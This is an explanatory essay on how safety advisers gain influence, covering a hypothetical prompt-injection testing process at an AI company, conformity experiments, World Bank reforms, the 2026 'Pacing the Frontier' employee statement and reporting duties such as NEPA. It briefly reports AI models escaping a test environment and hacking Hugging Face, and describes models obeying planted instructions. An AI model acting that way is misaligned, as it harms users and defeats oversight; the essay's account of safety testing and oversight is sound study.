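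Later that year, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of senators asked OpenAI whether it was keeping the promise and, if not, what share of its computing power went to safety research. According to NDTV, OpenAI replied that it was keeping the promise, so it did not have to answer the second question. Altman posted that the commitment covered safety work "across the entire company". OpenAI had some basis for this, since it had said in its 2023 announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But it had also called the new team its main research bet, and the team's members had understandably expected much of the computing power.

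Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, some for fear of losing their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But their account agrees with Leike's public complaint. A team of 25 with a famous co-founder and a public promise could not get the chips it needed, because chips were scarce and the rest of the company wanted them for its own work. Shlegeris's ten people, with their modest requests, might do better, but they could not carry out research that needs thousands of chips.

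### One request from proposal to decision

Suppose a safety researcher at an AI company wants to test how often each new model obeys malicious instructions, such as a sentence hidden in a web page that tells an assistant to forward the user's emails. Three weeks before a launch, she asks for ten days of testing. The product manager calls it a good idea and suggests trying it on the next model. Nobody has opposed her, but the current model is released without the test.

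She spends the next two months making the request cheaper, with the results in the table.

| | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Days added to the launch | 10 | None, because testing happens during training |
| Computing power | 200 chips for 10 days | 8 chips for 2 hours a week |
| Paperwork | An eight-page report from each of six product teams | None for the product teams |
| What counts as failing | Her team's judgment | Obeying more than 2 of 100 planted instructions |

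Over twelve weeks of training, the second version uses 192 chip-hours, compared with 48,000 for the first. The short test covers only known tricks, and a long one might have found new ones. But she now gets her results weeks before the launch, while engineers can still fix the model without missing the date. She also settles the limit with the product managers before anyone knows whose launch it might delay, so she has an answer when engineers ask what score is good enough.

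Next she looks for a team that will try the test. She describes it as a way to keep customers' emails private, which is true and already matters to the product manager. A respected engineer on that team runs it, finds a fault and tells the other teams. She also asks for a fixed number of chip-hours every quarter in her own budget, because she has seen what happened to a percentage that nobody had defined.

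The test still depends on her asking for it, so she persuades the head of engineering to add it to the standard release procedure. It then runs on every model unless a named manager signs a request to skip it and gives a reason in writing. Previously, a busy manager could avoid the test by doing nothing. The procedure assigns the test to a post instead of a person, so it can continue if she leaves or the company reorganises her team. Some of the companies that Ali and colleagues studied had similarly made an early assessment compulsory, and products with sensitive uses then went to a committee for approval.

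Eight weeks before the next launch, a model obeys 9 of 100 planted instructions. Engineers get this down to 4, which is still over the limit with five days left. The safety team recommends waiting a week or launching without the ability to read web pages. At a company with OpenAI's rules, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a safety advisory group would make a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone they designate would decide. That person may accept the remaining risk and launch, and is also responsible for providing the resources for further safeguards.

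The chief executive may well launch on time, but the researcher has put the question, with a number attached, to someone with the power to delay, and the company has a record of the answer. A default that takes little effort cannot do much more than that for a measure whose main drawback is the delay.

She also has to keep the limit from being raised. After a few awkward launches, a manager may propose allowing 10 obeyed instructions instead of 2, and every model would then pass without anyone having skipped the test. She can ask at the start that raising the limit require the same signature and written reason as skipping the test.

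## Finding allies inside and outside

The researcher could not have got the email test adopted without the engineer who tried it first and the head of engineering who made it standard.

A manager can dismiss one worried adviser as difficult, but this is harder when she has an ally. Allies in other departments also pass on information, such as the date by which the real decision will be made. Some can vote on or approve decisions when the adviser can't. Allies outside the institution can write to legislators or talk to newspapers, which an insider might be fired for doing. But allies have their own aims, and if colleagues think an adviser is working for outsiders, they may stop telling her things.

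### Experiments on lone dissenters

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch measured how much difference one ally makes. He asked American students which of three lines matched a fourth in length, a question that people answering alone got wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. Each student sat in a group of seven to nine and did not know that the others were working for Asch. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer. Asch reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) that the students gave the group's wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time in those rounds, although about a quarter never did.

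When Asch told one of the others to answer correctly, the students' errors fell to about a quarter of their previous rate. Their error rate was still only 9 per cent when one person disagreed with the majority by choosing a line that was even further off. Hearing anyone disagree seems to have helped the students trust their own eyes.

Asch also tried taking the ally away. In one version, the ally gave correct answers for six rounds and then joined the majority, and the student's errors rose abruptly. In another, the ally left the room, supposedly to see the dean, and errors rose less sharply. This suggests an adviser may lose more when an ally changes sides than when one resigns.

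Asch's students were trying to hold out against a group, while Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux (1969) tested whether two people could change a group's answers. They showed 36 blue slides to groups of six women, two of whom worked for the researchers. When the two called every slide green, the other four said "green" in 8.42 per cent of their answers, and about a third of the real participants said it at least once. When the two called only 24 of the slides green, the figure fell to 1.25 per cent. Groups without planted members almost never said it.

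The minority had to be consistent, and even then more than nine in ten answers were still "blue". But in a second experiment, participants later named a series of blue-green shades on their own, and those who had heard the consistent minority called more of them green, including people who had never said "green" in the group. In 1994, Wendy Wood and colleagues combined 97 studies of minority influence and found a similar pattern, with the strongest effects on private opinions and on related questions. An adviser who loses the argument in a meeting may therefore have shifted a colleague's view a little without either of them noticing.

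Damon Centola and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, tested how large a determined minority has to be to change a group's convention. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, pairs of people saw a photograph of a face, typed a name for it, and earned money if their names matched. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then brought in people who always used a different one. When these people made up less than about 25 per cent of a group, nearly everyone else kept the old name. At 25 per cent or more, most of the group switched, and in one case a single extra person made the difference.

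Treating 25 per cent as a recruitment target would be a mistake. The participants didn't care which name won, as long as they matched their partners. Some office habits are like that, such as which checks a team considers normal before a release. Delaying a launch is different because some people lose money or status.

The people in all these experiments were also strangers of equal rank who would probably never meet again. In a real hierarchy, the majority can stop inviting the minority to meetings, and a chief executive can overrule the whole staff. Asch's line comparisons also had an obvious right answer, whereas colleagues arguing about a rare danger may all be unsure. When they are, an ally who knows something relevant is more useful than one who simply agrees.

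Real advisers can also do things the experimenters did not allow, such as choosing their allies, talking to them before the meeting and waiting for a better moment. The experiments are good evidence for bringing at least one person who really shares the view, rather than a colleague playing the critic, and for not wavering in public. They are much weaker evidence about whether the person in charge will give way.

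### Officials as allies

Feminists in the US government helped create the outside organisation they needed. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission began enforcing a ban on sex discrimination at work in 1965, but it still let employers advertise jobs in separate columns for men and women. Sonia Pressman Fuentes, a lawyer at the commission, later recalled telling the writer Betty Friedan that women needed an equivalent of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. Friedan and others founded the National Organization for Women in 1966, and its members picketed the commission the following year. In 1968 the commission ruled against the separate columns. The organisation had also lobbied and gone to court, so it is unclear how much the picket contributed.

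Banaszak argues that such officials were more useful to the movement than sympathizers who did not belong to it would have been. Members of the movement did not have to negotiate with one another, and they shared information more freely because they wanted the same result. They also worked across the government, including in departments that had little to do with women's issues, so they could hear about plans that a women's bureau might have missed.

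The women who could get senior government jobs were not typical of the women's movement, however, and Banaszak thinks this affected which policies the government adopted. The civil-rights movement had fewer insiders in the 1960s because discrimination had largely kept African Americans out of government. Advisers who look for allies among people like themselves may get help quickly but still overlook groups missing from their institution.

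Allies need not come from a movement, as Brazil's environment ministry shows. *Bureaucratic Activism* (Abers 2019) examines the ministry's Green Grants programme, which paid poor families to conserve the protected areas where they lived. Many activists joined the ministry after the Workers' Party took office in 2003, and most had left a few years after 2007. Over the same period, the ministry replaced thousands of temporary employees with permanent civil servants. Abers found that these new officials carried on the activists' cause, even when this meant contesting their superiors' priorities.

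Their secure jobs probably helped, since a permanent official risks less by annoying a superior than someone on a short contract does. The ministry's work may also have attracted people who already cared about forests, or led others to care about them. Abers studied one programme in a ministry whose official purpose was the environment, so officials in a finance ministry might behave differently. But the case suggests that advisers should pay attention to how their institution hires, because well-chosen officials can stay on after a sympathetic minister leaves.

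Allies of different kinds seem to persuade officials better than allies of the same kind. When an American agency writes a binding rule, it must publish a draft, invite comments and explain in the final version how it dealt with them. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar, interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), compared the wording of comments signed by several groups with that of the final rules, using about 350 rules that some 90 agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015.

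Coalitions that mixed different kinds of organisation, such as a company and a civil-liberties group, had significantly more influence. Combining Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning groups, having more money or including businesses gave no such advantage. Dwidar argues that agencies favour proposals that represent a wide range of interests. Agencies also want to avoid lawsuits from groups they have ignored, and a mixed coalition can often supply both technical detail and evidence of broad support.

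Similar wording does not prove that a comment caused a change. A company and a civil-liberties group may agree only on a moderate proposal, which the agency might have accepted from anyone. Still, an official who privately favours such a proposal can point to the joint comment in the public record, which will carry more weight than her own opinion.

Rachel Potter, a former White House budget official interviewed in the same programme, found that interest groups also monitor agencies for legislators and judges who lack the time to do it themselves. Agencies respond by writing longer and less readable rules when they expect opposition. An outside ally that can read several hundred technical pages may therefore be more useful to an adviser than one with many members.

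### How the World Bank came to require environmental assessments

In 1970 the World Bank appointed an environmental adviser, James Lee, earlier than most development agencies. But well into the 1980s, Lee's office had only a handful of specialists to review hundreds of loans, and they often saw a project only when it was nearly ready for approval. Robert Wade, a political economist who had worked at the Bank, describes their struggle in *Greening the Bank* (1997). Project managers advanced by getting loans approved, so they had little reason to welcome a late objection.

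In 1981 the Bank began lending Brazil more than $400 million for Polonoroeste, a development scheme in the north-western Amazon. Most of the money went on paving a highway of about 1,500 kilometres to the frontier state of Rondônia. The plan included protection for forests and Indigenous land. David Price, an anthropologist the Bank had hired as a consultant, warned that the Brazilian agency responsible for Indigenous people would not protect them, but the Bank went ahead. Settlers arrived along the road faster than expected, cleared forest on poor soil and moved on, while the promised protection lagged behind.

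The Bank's specialists knew about the damage but could not campaign against their employer. In 1983 a few environmental groups in Washington began campaigning instead. Bruce Rich, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, and others persuaded congressional committees to hold hearings, and sympathetic Bank staff passed the campaigners information and internal documents. José Lutzenberger, a Brazilian environmentalist, testified about Rondônia, which made it harder for the Bank to dismiss the complaint as an American preoccupation.

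In October 1984 campaigners from several countries wrote to the Bank's president and received a dismissive reply from a lower official. They took it to Senator Robert Kasten, a Republican who chaired the subcommittee that approved American contributions to the Bank. Kasten disliked foreign aid and also objected to the brush-off. He wrote to the Bank and to the US Treasury, and in early 1985 the Bank suspended payments for Polonoroeste, the first time it had done so mainly on environmental grounds.

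None of the people involved could have managed this alone. The staff could see the files, the campaigners could publish, and Kasten could threaten the budget. But Kasten wanted a more accountable Bank or a smaller one, while the specialists wanted it to lend more carefully. An alliance between people with different aims can win a particular decision, but an adviser who relies on it has to consider what the ally will want next.

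The specialists used the crisis to get permanent rules. Barber Conable, a former Republican congressman who became the Bank's president in 1986, knew how much the Bank depended on Congress. In May 1987 he publicly admitted that the Bank had been part of the problem, called Polonoroeste a sobering example, and announced a central Environment Department and environmental units in the regional offices. In 1989 the Bank issued a directive, revised in 1991, that required environmental assessments of projects likely to do serious harm.

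Under the directive, Bank staff sorted each proposed project by its likely effects. A large dam or highway needed a full assessment, which the borrowing government had to prepare, while a project such as teacher training might need none. A specialist no longer had to persuade a project manager to consider those effects. Congress strengthened the specialists' position in December 1989 with a measure sponsored by Representative Nancy Pelosi. It barred the American member of the Bank's board from voting for a project with significant environmental effects unless an assessment had been available for at least 120 days, which gave campaigners time to read it and object.

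It took outside pressure to get the rules enforced. In 1985 the Bank agreed to lend $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam on India's Narmada river before the environmental studies were complete. After years of protest by villagers who would lose their homes and by their supporters abroad, the Bank commissioned an independent review under Bradford Morse, a former head of the United Nations Development Programme. In 1992 the Morse review found that the Bank had broken its own policies and recommended that it step back. The Bank's board voted to continue under conditions, and India gave up the rest of the loan in March 1993. Later that year the board created an Inspection Panel, which hears complaints from people harmed by a project that the Bank has ignored its rules.

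Jonathan Fox and L. David Brown, who collected studies of these campaigns in *The Struggle for Accountability* (1998), argue that insiders and outsiders strengthened each other. Protest gave reform-minded staff a hearing, and the policies those staff wrote gave protesters a standard to hold the Bank to. Fox and Brown also found that the Bank often failed to follow the policies, particularly where outside pressure was weak. Many project managers still treated the assessment as a hurdle to clear. But the reforms made some of the most destructive projects harder to approve, which the specialists had not managed alone in more than a decade.

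Borrowing governments reasonably objected that the American Congress, which no Brazilian or Indian had elected, was in effect rewriting the terms on which Brazil and India could borrow. Campaigners could reply that the villagers along the Narmada had not had much of a say either. The method also depended on the Bank's need for regular contributions from donor governments. An AI company funded by revenue and investors has no equivalent of Kasten's subcommittee, although a government can refuse to buy its products or restrict its exports.

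### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In July 2026 safety-minded employees of AI companies looked for allies among their rivals' staff. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The following week, on 28 July, employees of several companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

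The petition had 1,134 signers on the first evening, according to a copy that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*, and 1,171 in an early version of the site. A week later it had more than 1,300, according to *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office. In the first evening's copy, 533 signers worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Almost a quarter withheld their names. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, signed under his own name.

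Many signers were powerful, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Their names protected junior staff, since a researcher runs little risk by signing beside her own chief executive. Rivals' names helped too, because no employer could complain that its staff were proposing to put only their own company at a disadvantage. The signers' view was hardly a minority one at Anthropic, but it was closer to being one in Washington, where the administration wanted to win the AI race.

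The letter's signers were a small share of the workforce. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes Andrew Trask's estimates that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These figures are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. The share among leading researchers was higher. In November 2023, by contrast, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, who returned within days.

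One of thezvi's readers drew the same comparison and expected the new statement to fail. The reader argued that staff can put pressure on their own managers but have little influence over a government that does not want to let international bodies make decisions about a military technology. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, thought such statements very useful, because officials know they cannot judge the technology themselves and a credible public signal helps them justify acting.

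### Why the signers asked for tools

The signers all asked for a way to slow AI development, but they disagreed about whether and when to use it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity had to coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another OpenAI employee supported the statement but opposed any stop.

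In thezvi's analysis, the word "pace" helped because it avoided the associations of "pause" and "shutdown", and the organisers kept the coalition broad by not saying how bad the worst outcome might be. They also mentioned the government's existing work on monitoring new models, which thezvi reads as a way of making the request easier for the White House to accept. This was issue selling as Dutton and Ashford had described it, but directed at a government instead of a boss.

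The request also had a practical basis, because a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one, and companies that agree to stop together may break the law. A month earlier, Nicholas Felstead (2026) had asked in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* whether antitrust rules would prevent a coordinated pause. A pause also requires a way to check that everyone has paused, especially across borders. On this reasoning, people who wanted an immediate pause needed the tools as much as anyone.

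Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the organisers had given away too much. He welcomed the statement as progress but called "pace" a weasel word. He complained that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean hacking, while many signers meant human extinction. He wanted the text to mention the option to stop before automated research ran out of control. thezvi also preferred that wording but believed it would have lost many signatures. Neither claim can be tested, but Soares identified a real loss, because officials who read the statement quickly could agree with it without learning what its signers feared.

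News coverage often lost the statement's careful wording. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, opened by saying that staff had urged the government to slow AI. Washenko (2026), in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, described the statement as a request for regulation, a word the signers had avoided. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote that the signers were not asking any company to slow down at the moment, but the headline referred to a "slowdown plan". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, was blunter: "It is not a call to stop."

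The headline writers were partly right, since a tool for pacing is a tool for slowing down, but they left out the condition that had let sceptics sign. Advisers who choose a word for the sake of a coalition should expect opponents and journalists to replace it with a simpler one, and be ready to defend that one too.

### What companies and governments did next

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement at once. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it, and he had talked to the White House about building the tools, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Meta declined to comment, although its chief scientist had signed. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that superintelligence should not be restricted to a few institutions and expressed surprise at so much "doom" in the debate, according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic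 back calls for US to pace tech development*.

Politicians offered support but no tools. Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, backed the statement on 4 August and called for mandatory rules on AI. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 4 September state legislators responsible for three of the country's strongest AI safety laws wrote to the companies, asking them to agree on a pacing framework among themselves without delay (New York State Assembly, 2026).

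The chief executives went further than their staff had asked. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and within nine hours Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis had backed its direction, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman also said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal would look like an attempt to write rules in their own favour.

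The coalition was vulnerable to Sacks's suspicion because its members, though from rival companies, all came from one industry. Dwidar's results suggest that officials respond better to a mixture of organisations. A statement that insurers, hospitals or trade unions had signed alongside the researchers would have been harder to portray as self-interested.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that Amodei made one promise that did not depend on anyone else, which was to give outside evaluators offices, badges, laptops and access like that of employees at Anthropic. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also wanted an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

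The signers had addressed their request to the US government, which turned it down. Two days after Amodei's essay, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that the president had told journalists whoever wins with AI wins. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), Trump saw AI mainly as a contest with China and wanted minimal regulation, and Congress was too divided to act.

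It is hard to say how much the statement contributed to what the companies did. On the day it appeared, Altman had already suggested in a podcast interview that AI development might need pacing. The attack on Hugging Face had frightened people in the industry, Coxon's resignation in September drew more attention, and an election was approaching. OpenAI halted training for two weeks in August in response to the attack. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a partial halt that was apparently also a response to it. The statement's clearest effect was to let employees and executives at rival companies see how many of the others were worried. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had moved to Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing and urged the companies to start designing the tools before the government became involved.

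## How a duty to report changes what an agency does

Allies change jobs, lose elections or lose interest. While outside support was strong, the World Bank's environmental specialists guarded against this by getting a rule that made assessments compulsory. Such a rule is a reporting duty, a legal or internal obligation to produce a document about risks before or after acting.

The best-known example is the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. Before a federal agency builds, funds or approves a project that will significantly affect the environment, it must write an environmental impact statement that describes the likely effects, including any unavoidable harm, and compares the project with alternatives. It must also consult other agencies that know the subject. The agency may then approve even a very damaging project, because NEPA does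 not require it to give the environment any particular weight.

### From a document to a different road

Suppose a highway agency wants to build a road across a marsh, and nobody on its staff can predict what will happen to the fish. To write the environmental impact statement, the agency has to hire a biologist. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) points out that such scientists probably care about fish, and so bring a new point of view into the agency's discussions.

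The duty also entitles the biologist to some of the engineers' time. Because she has to compare alternatives, they must sketch at least one other route while moving the road is still cheap. An adviser without a reporting duty would have to ask for this as a favour, like the safety researcher who wanted ten days of testing before a launch.

A duty to report puts a safety reviewer's findings on record. Once she has written that a planned road will drain a marsh, the director can still choose that route but cannot claim later that nobody knew. Some directors will prefer to move the road.

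Outsiders can then use the draft to challenge the agency. A fishing club can read it, hire its own expert and show that the agency has underestimated how much water the road will divert. If officials ignore the objection, the club can sue, and a judge can hold up construction until they deal with it. The club has to prove only that the agency did not examine the road properly, not that the road is a bad idea.

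### Taylor's analysts and their critics

In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor studied how this worked in practice at the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and harbours, and the Forest Service, which manages the national forests and sells timber from them. Engineers dominated the Corps and foresters dominated the Forest Service, but both agencies now had to include people who studied the damage their projects did.

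Taylor argued that these analysts and the agencies' outside critics needed each other. An analyst inside the Corps sees the plans early and knows which figures are weak, but the engineers make the decisions and influence her career. A conservation group can embarrass the Corps or sue it, but it usually hears about a dam late and cannot afford to survey a whole river. An impact statement gives the group some of the analyst's knowledge. Because the group can sue, she can warn the engineers that the statement will not survive in court, a reason they will accept even if she has not persuaded them that the river matters.

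NEPA's drafters assumed that agencies would carry out the duty to report on their own and gave nobody the job of enforcing it, according to the law professors Bamberger and Mulligan in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008). Many agencies resisted. In 1973 the environmental lawyer Joseph Sax predicted that such laws would produce little except material for law reviews and contracts for consultants.

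The White House's Council on Environmental Quality and the federal courts changed this. The council issued increasingly detailed guidelines, and from 1971 judges ruled that they could review whether agencies had complied. That year a judge stopped work on the Corps' Gillham Dam in Arkansas because the impact statement was inadequate. The Corps wrote a better one, the judge let work resume in 1972, and the Corps finished the dam. The lawsuit delayed the dam by more than a year, which gave engineers planning the next one a reason to listen to their biologists sooner.

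Taylor wrote in 1984 that environmental concerns had officially become part of every agency's charter. He found that an environmental unit's effectiveness depended on its commitment, autonomy, clear goals and outside support. Schlanger reached a similar view about civil-rights offices thirty years later.

Official recognition did not always change decisions. Vejjajiva (2023) argues in *Barking Up the Wrong Tree* that the Forest Service has often favoured timber harvesting over environmental protection, and that several of its NEPA reviews show this. NEPA's effect is also hard to separate from other changes in the 1970s, when public concern was rising and Congress passed laws on clean water and endangered species that set actual limits on what agencies could do. Taylor's evidence is strongest on how analysts gained influence inside the two agencies, and weaker on how many rivers and forests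 they protected.

### Two departments under one privacy law

Congress borrowed the idea for privacy in the E-Government Act of 2002. Before building or buying a computer system that holds personal information, an agency must write a privacy impact assessment. The White House budget office told agencies to identify the threats, discuss alternatives, explain the final design and list any choices they made because of the assessment. Bamberger and Mulligan compared how two departments carried out this duty when both wanted to add remotely readable radio chips to travel documents.

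The State Department planned a passport with a radio chip holding the bearer's photograph and personal details. A stranger with the right equipment might read the chip without the owner noticing (known as skimming) or use it to pick out Americans in a crowd. The department's published assessment was seven paragraphs long and did not mention the chip or its risks. In February 2005 officials proposed leaving the data unencrypted, arguing that it was already printed in the passport. Internal papers later showed that staff had discussed skimming in January 2003, but the department ordered no tests until several months after the assessment.

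After critics objected, the department added shielding to the cover, a code that limited access to authorised readers, and encryption. The changes delayed the passport by a year. Because officials had left the risks out of the assessment, they added protections to a finished design and never publicly examined whether a radio chip was the right choice.

The Department of Homeland Security wanted to put tags in the paper forms that foreign visitors carry, to record when they left the country by land. Its two assessments for the visitor-tracking programme, US-VISIT, were 8 and 33 pages long and explained how data would move through the system, listing each threat beside a way to reduce it. The tag was to hold only a number, which would mean little to anyone without access to the department's database. The chief privacy officer met privacy and immigration groups, and some of their concerns led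 to design changes. But Senator Joseph Lieberman, who wrote the act, had complained in 2003 that the department had not done or published an assessment of the programme's biometric technology.

The department abandoned the tags in 2007 because they could not show that the person leaving was the person who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the assessments, and the attention they attracted, made this flaw easier to see. Congress's auditors had also reported that the tags were unreliable in tests, so the programme might have ended anyway.

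### Why Homeland Security took the duty seriously

The law was the same for both departments, and neither faced much pressure from courts or Congress, so Bamberger and Mulligan looked for the cause inside the departments. The biggest difference was Nuala O'Connor Kelly, Homeland Security's chief privacy officer. Congress had created her post, the first of its kind in the federal government. Kelly was well known among privacy professionals, reported directly to the department's secretary, Tom Ridge, and had his support. She maintained that neither Ridge nor the White House should edit her office's reports, and she mostly succeeded in keeping them from doing so. This independence let her use outside pressure inside the department, because colleagues knew she might tell Congress or the press when they fell short.

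At the State Department, the senior official for privacy was the assistant secretary for administration, who had many other duties. Career civil servants did the daily work. Some had impressive experience, but they had nothing like Kelly's rank or access.

Kelly also hired both technologists and lawyers, and placed privacy officers inside operating units, including US-VISIT. Her staff included Rebecca Richards, who later ran the NSA's civil-liberties office. Such staff could question a technical design, whereas other agencies' privacy offices had grown out of units that handled records requests. Kelly persuaded Ridge to set up an advisory committee of outside experts, mostly from companies and universities, which called in officials to explain their projects. Bamberger and Mulligan cite psychological research showing that people think harder about objections when they must justify a decision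 to someone whose views they do not know in advance.

This explanation fits both cases, but two cases are too few to separate the effect of Kelly's rank from the effects of her staff and character. Some of the account comes from an interview with Kelly. The committee also cannot be the reason for the quality of the 2004 assessments, because the department did not announce its first members until February 2005.

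Kelly's office had done good work on one prominent programme, but Homeland Security as a whole did not take the duty seriously. In 2006 it lacked a complete or current assessment for 76 per cent of the systems that needed one, among the worst records in government. The State Department reported having assessments for 151 per cent of its systems, apparently because it counted differently.

The advantage did not last. After Kelly resigned, the post was empty for ten months. A new secretary, Michael Chertoff, moved much of the privacy office's policy authority to a central policy office. Kelly's successor, Hugo Teufel, used the post's powers less and had weaker ties to privacy specialists outside government. The law had not changed, so the duty alone had not produced the better assessments.

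### Fire alarms and police patrols

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) explain in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* why outside readers matter so much to a reporting duty. They asked why Congress seemed to spend so little time checking whether agencies followed its laws. In what they called police-patrol oversight, legislators and their staff inspect a sample of an agency's work and look for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to find violations themselves, such as access to documents and the right to sue, and acts when someone complains.

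McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had good reasons to prefer alarms to patrols, and had not neglected oversight. Legislators on patrol spend most of their time on officials who are doing nothing wrong, and may miss the violations that voters care about. With an alarm, other people do the searching, and legislators get the credit for helping whoever complained.

This kind of oversight works well under NEPA because a dam has a specific location, the people who live there know the river, and the statement reaches them before construction starts. It works poorly for privacy assessments. A traveller cannot tell whether somebody has read the chip in her passport, and would need technical documents and laboratory equipment to find out whether anyone could. The E-Government Act did not require agencies to consult the public while writing an assessment. When a privacy group requested drafts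 of one, a court let the government withhold them because officials had not yet made their decision. By early 2008, nobody had challenged an assessment in court.

Routine oversight was weak too. The White House budget office was supposed to receive each privacy impact assessment with the agency's budget request, but it left privacy to a policy analyst who had little power to challenge anyone. Bamberger and Mulligan searched ten years of the *Congressional Record* and found 49 mentions of the assessments, mostly in passing, and no debate about them.

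Alarms also favour some people over others. A town with a law firm and a local newspaper can raise one more easily than a scattered group of migrant workers, even if the workers face more harm. People may also raise an alarm to serve their own interests, as when a landowner cites a rare bird to stop a wind farm that would spoil the view. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) later revised the theory to ask when legislators can learn anything reliable from such reports. Laws that make AI developers report on risk face the same problem, because few outsiders can tell whether the reports are accurate.

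### Paperwork that changes nothing

When officials have to produce a document but expect no informed reader, the easiest approach is to use boilerplate, wording that would fit almost any project. The State Department's passport assessment was close to this. Its seven paragraphs could have described many databases, and they didn't mention the chip that made this one dangerous.

Even a good privacy assessment can make no difference if the agency does it too late. Bamberger and Mulligan suspect that the State Department never did a full assessment, or did one only after designing the system. In 2022 GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, reported that agencies did not always start privacy assessments early enough to affect decisions. It also found that privacy staff could not hold colleagues accountable for writing them. In 2024 EPIC, a privacy advocacy group that has sued to obtain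 assessments, complained that agencies consistently failed to produce the ones the law required.

A late report can still warn the public and help the next project. But once an agency has signed a contract, its staff have a reason to describe the chosen system as acceptable, and the analyst who writes the report is then defending a decision that has already been made.

Long reports can be empty too. Fear of lawsuits encourages officials to include everything a judge might ask about, whether or not it would affect the decision. Neither a director nor most people living near the project are likely to read thousands of pages. In 2023 Congress limited most impact statements to 150 pages and two years of preparation.

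The sociologist Lauren Edelman gave a more general account of how organisations can meet a legal duty without changing what they do. Her 1992 article, which Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* summarises, concerned American civil-rights law. Congress had banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what counted as compliance. Many created equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination policies, which showed regulators and employees that the company took the law seriously but left managers largely free to hire and promote as before.

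This is symbolic compliance, meeting a rule with offices and paperwork that leave conduct unchanged. Edelman thought it most likely where a law is vague, regulates procedures more than results, and has weak enforcement. Privacy assessments meet all three conditions. NEPA meets the first two, but for decades judges enforced it, so the third did not apply.

Edelman later argued that judges can make the problem worse. In *Working Law* (2016), she found that they often treated an employer's policies and complaint procedures as evidence that it had not discriminated, without asking whether the procedures worked. Companies had in effect helped decide what the law required of them. An employer with a well-written policy could be in a stronger legal position than one without, even if it treated its workers no better.

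Symbolic offices sometimes become useful. The people hired to run them may believe in the work, as Taylor found with some biologists at the Corps, and a published policy gives employees something to quote. But Edelman's findings explain why such staff need someone outside to check results. A manager who already has the certificate has little reason to pay for the change it is supposed to represent.

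### The railway in Utah

In May 2025 the US Supreme Court made outside challenges to impact statements much harder. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and published an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages before approving the line in December 2021. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued, arguing that the board had not fully analysed the pollution from the extra oil drilling in Utah and the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. A federal appeals court agreed and cancelled the approval in 2023.

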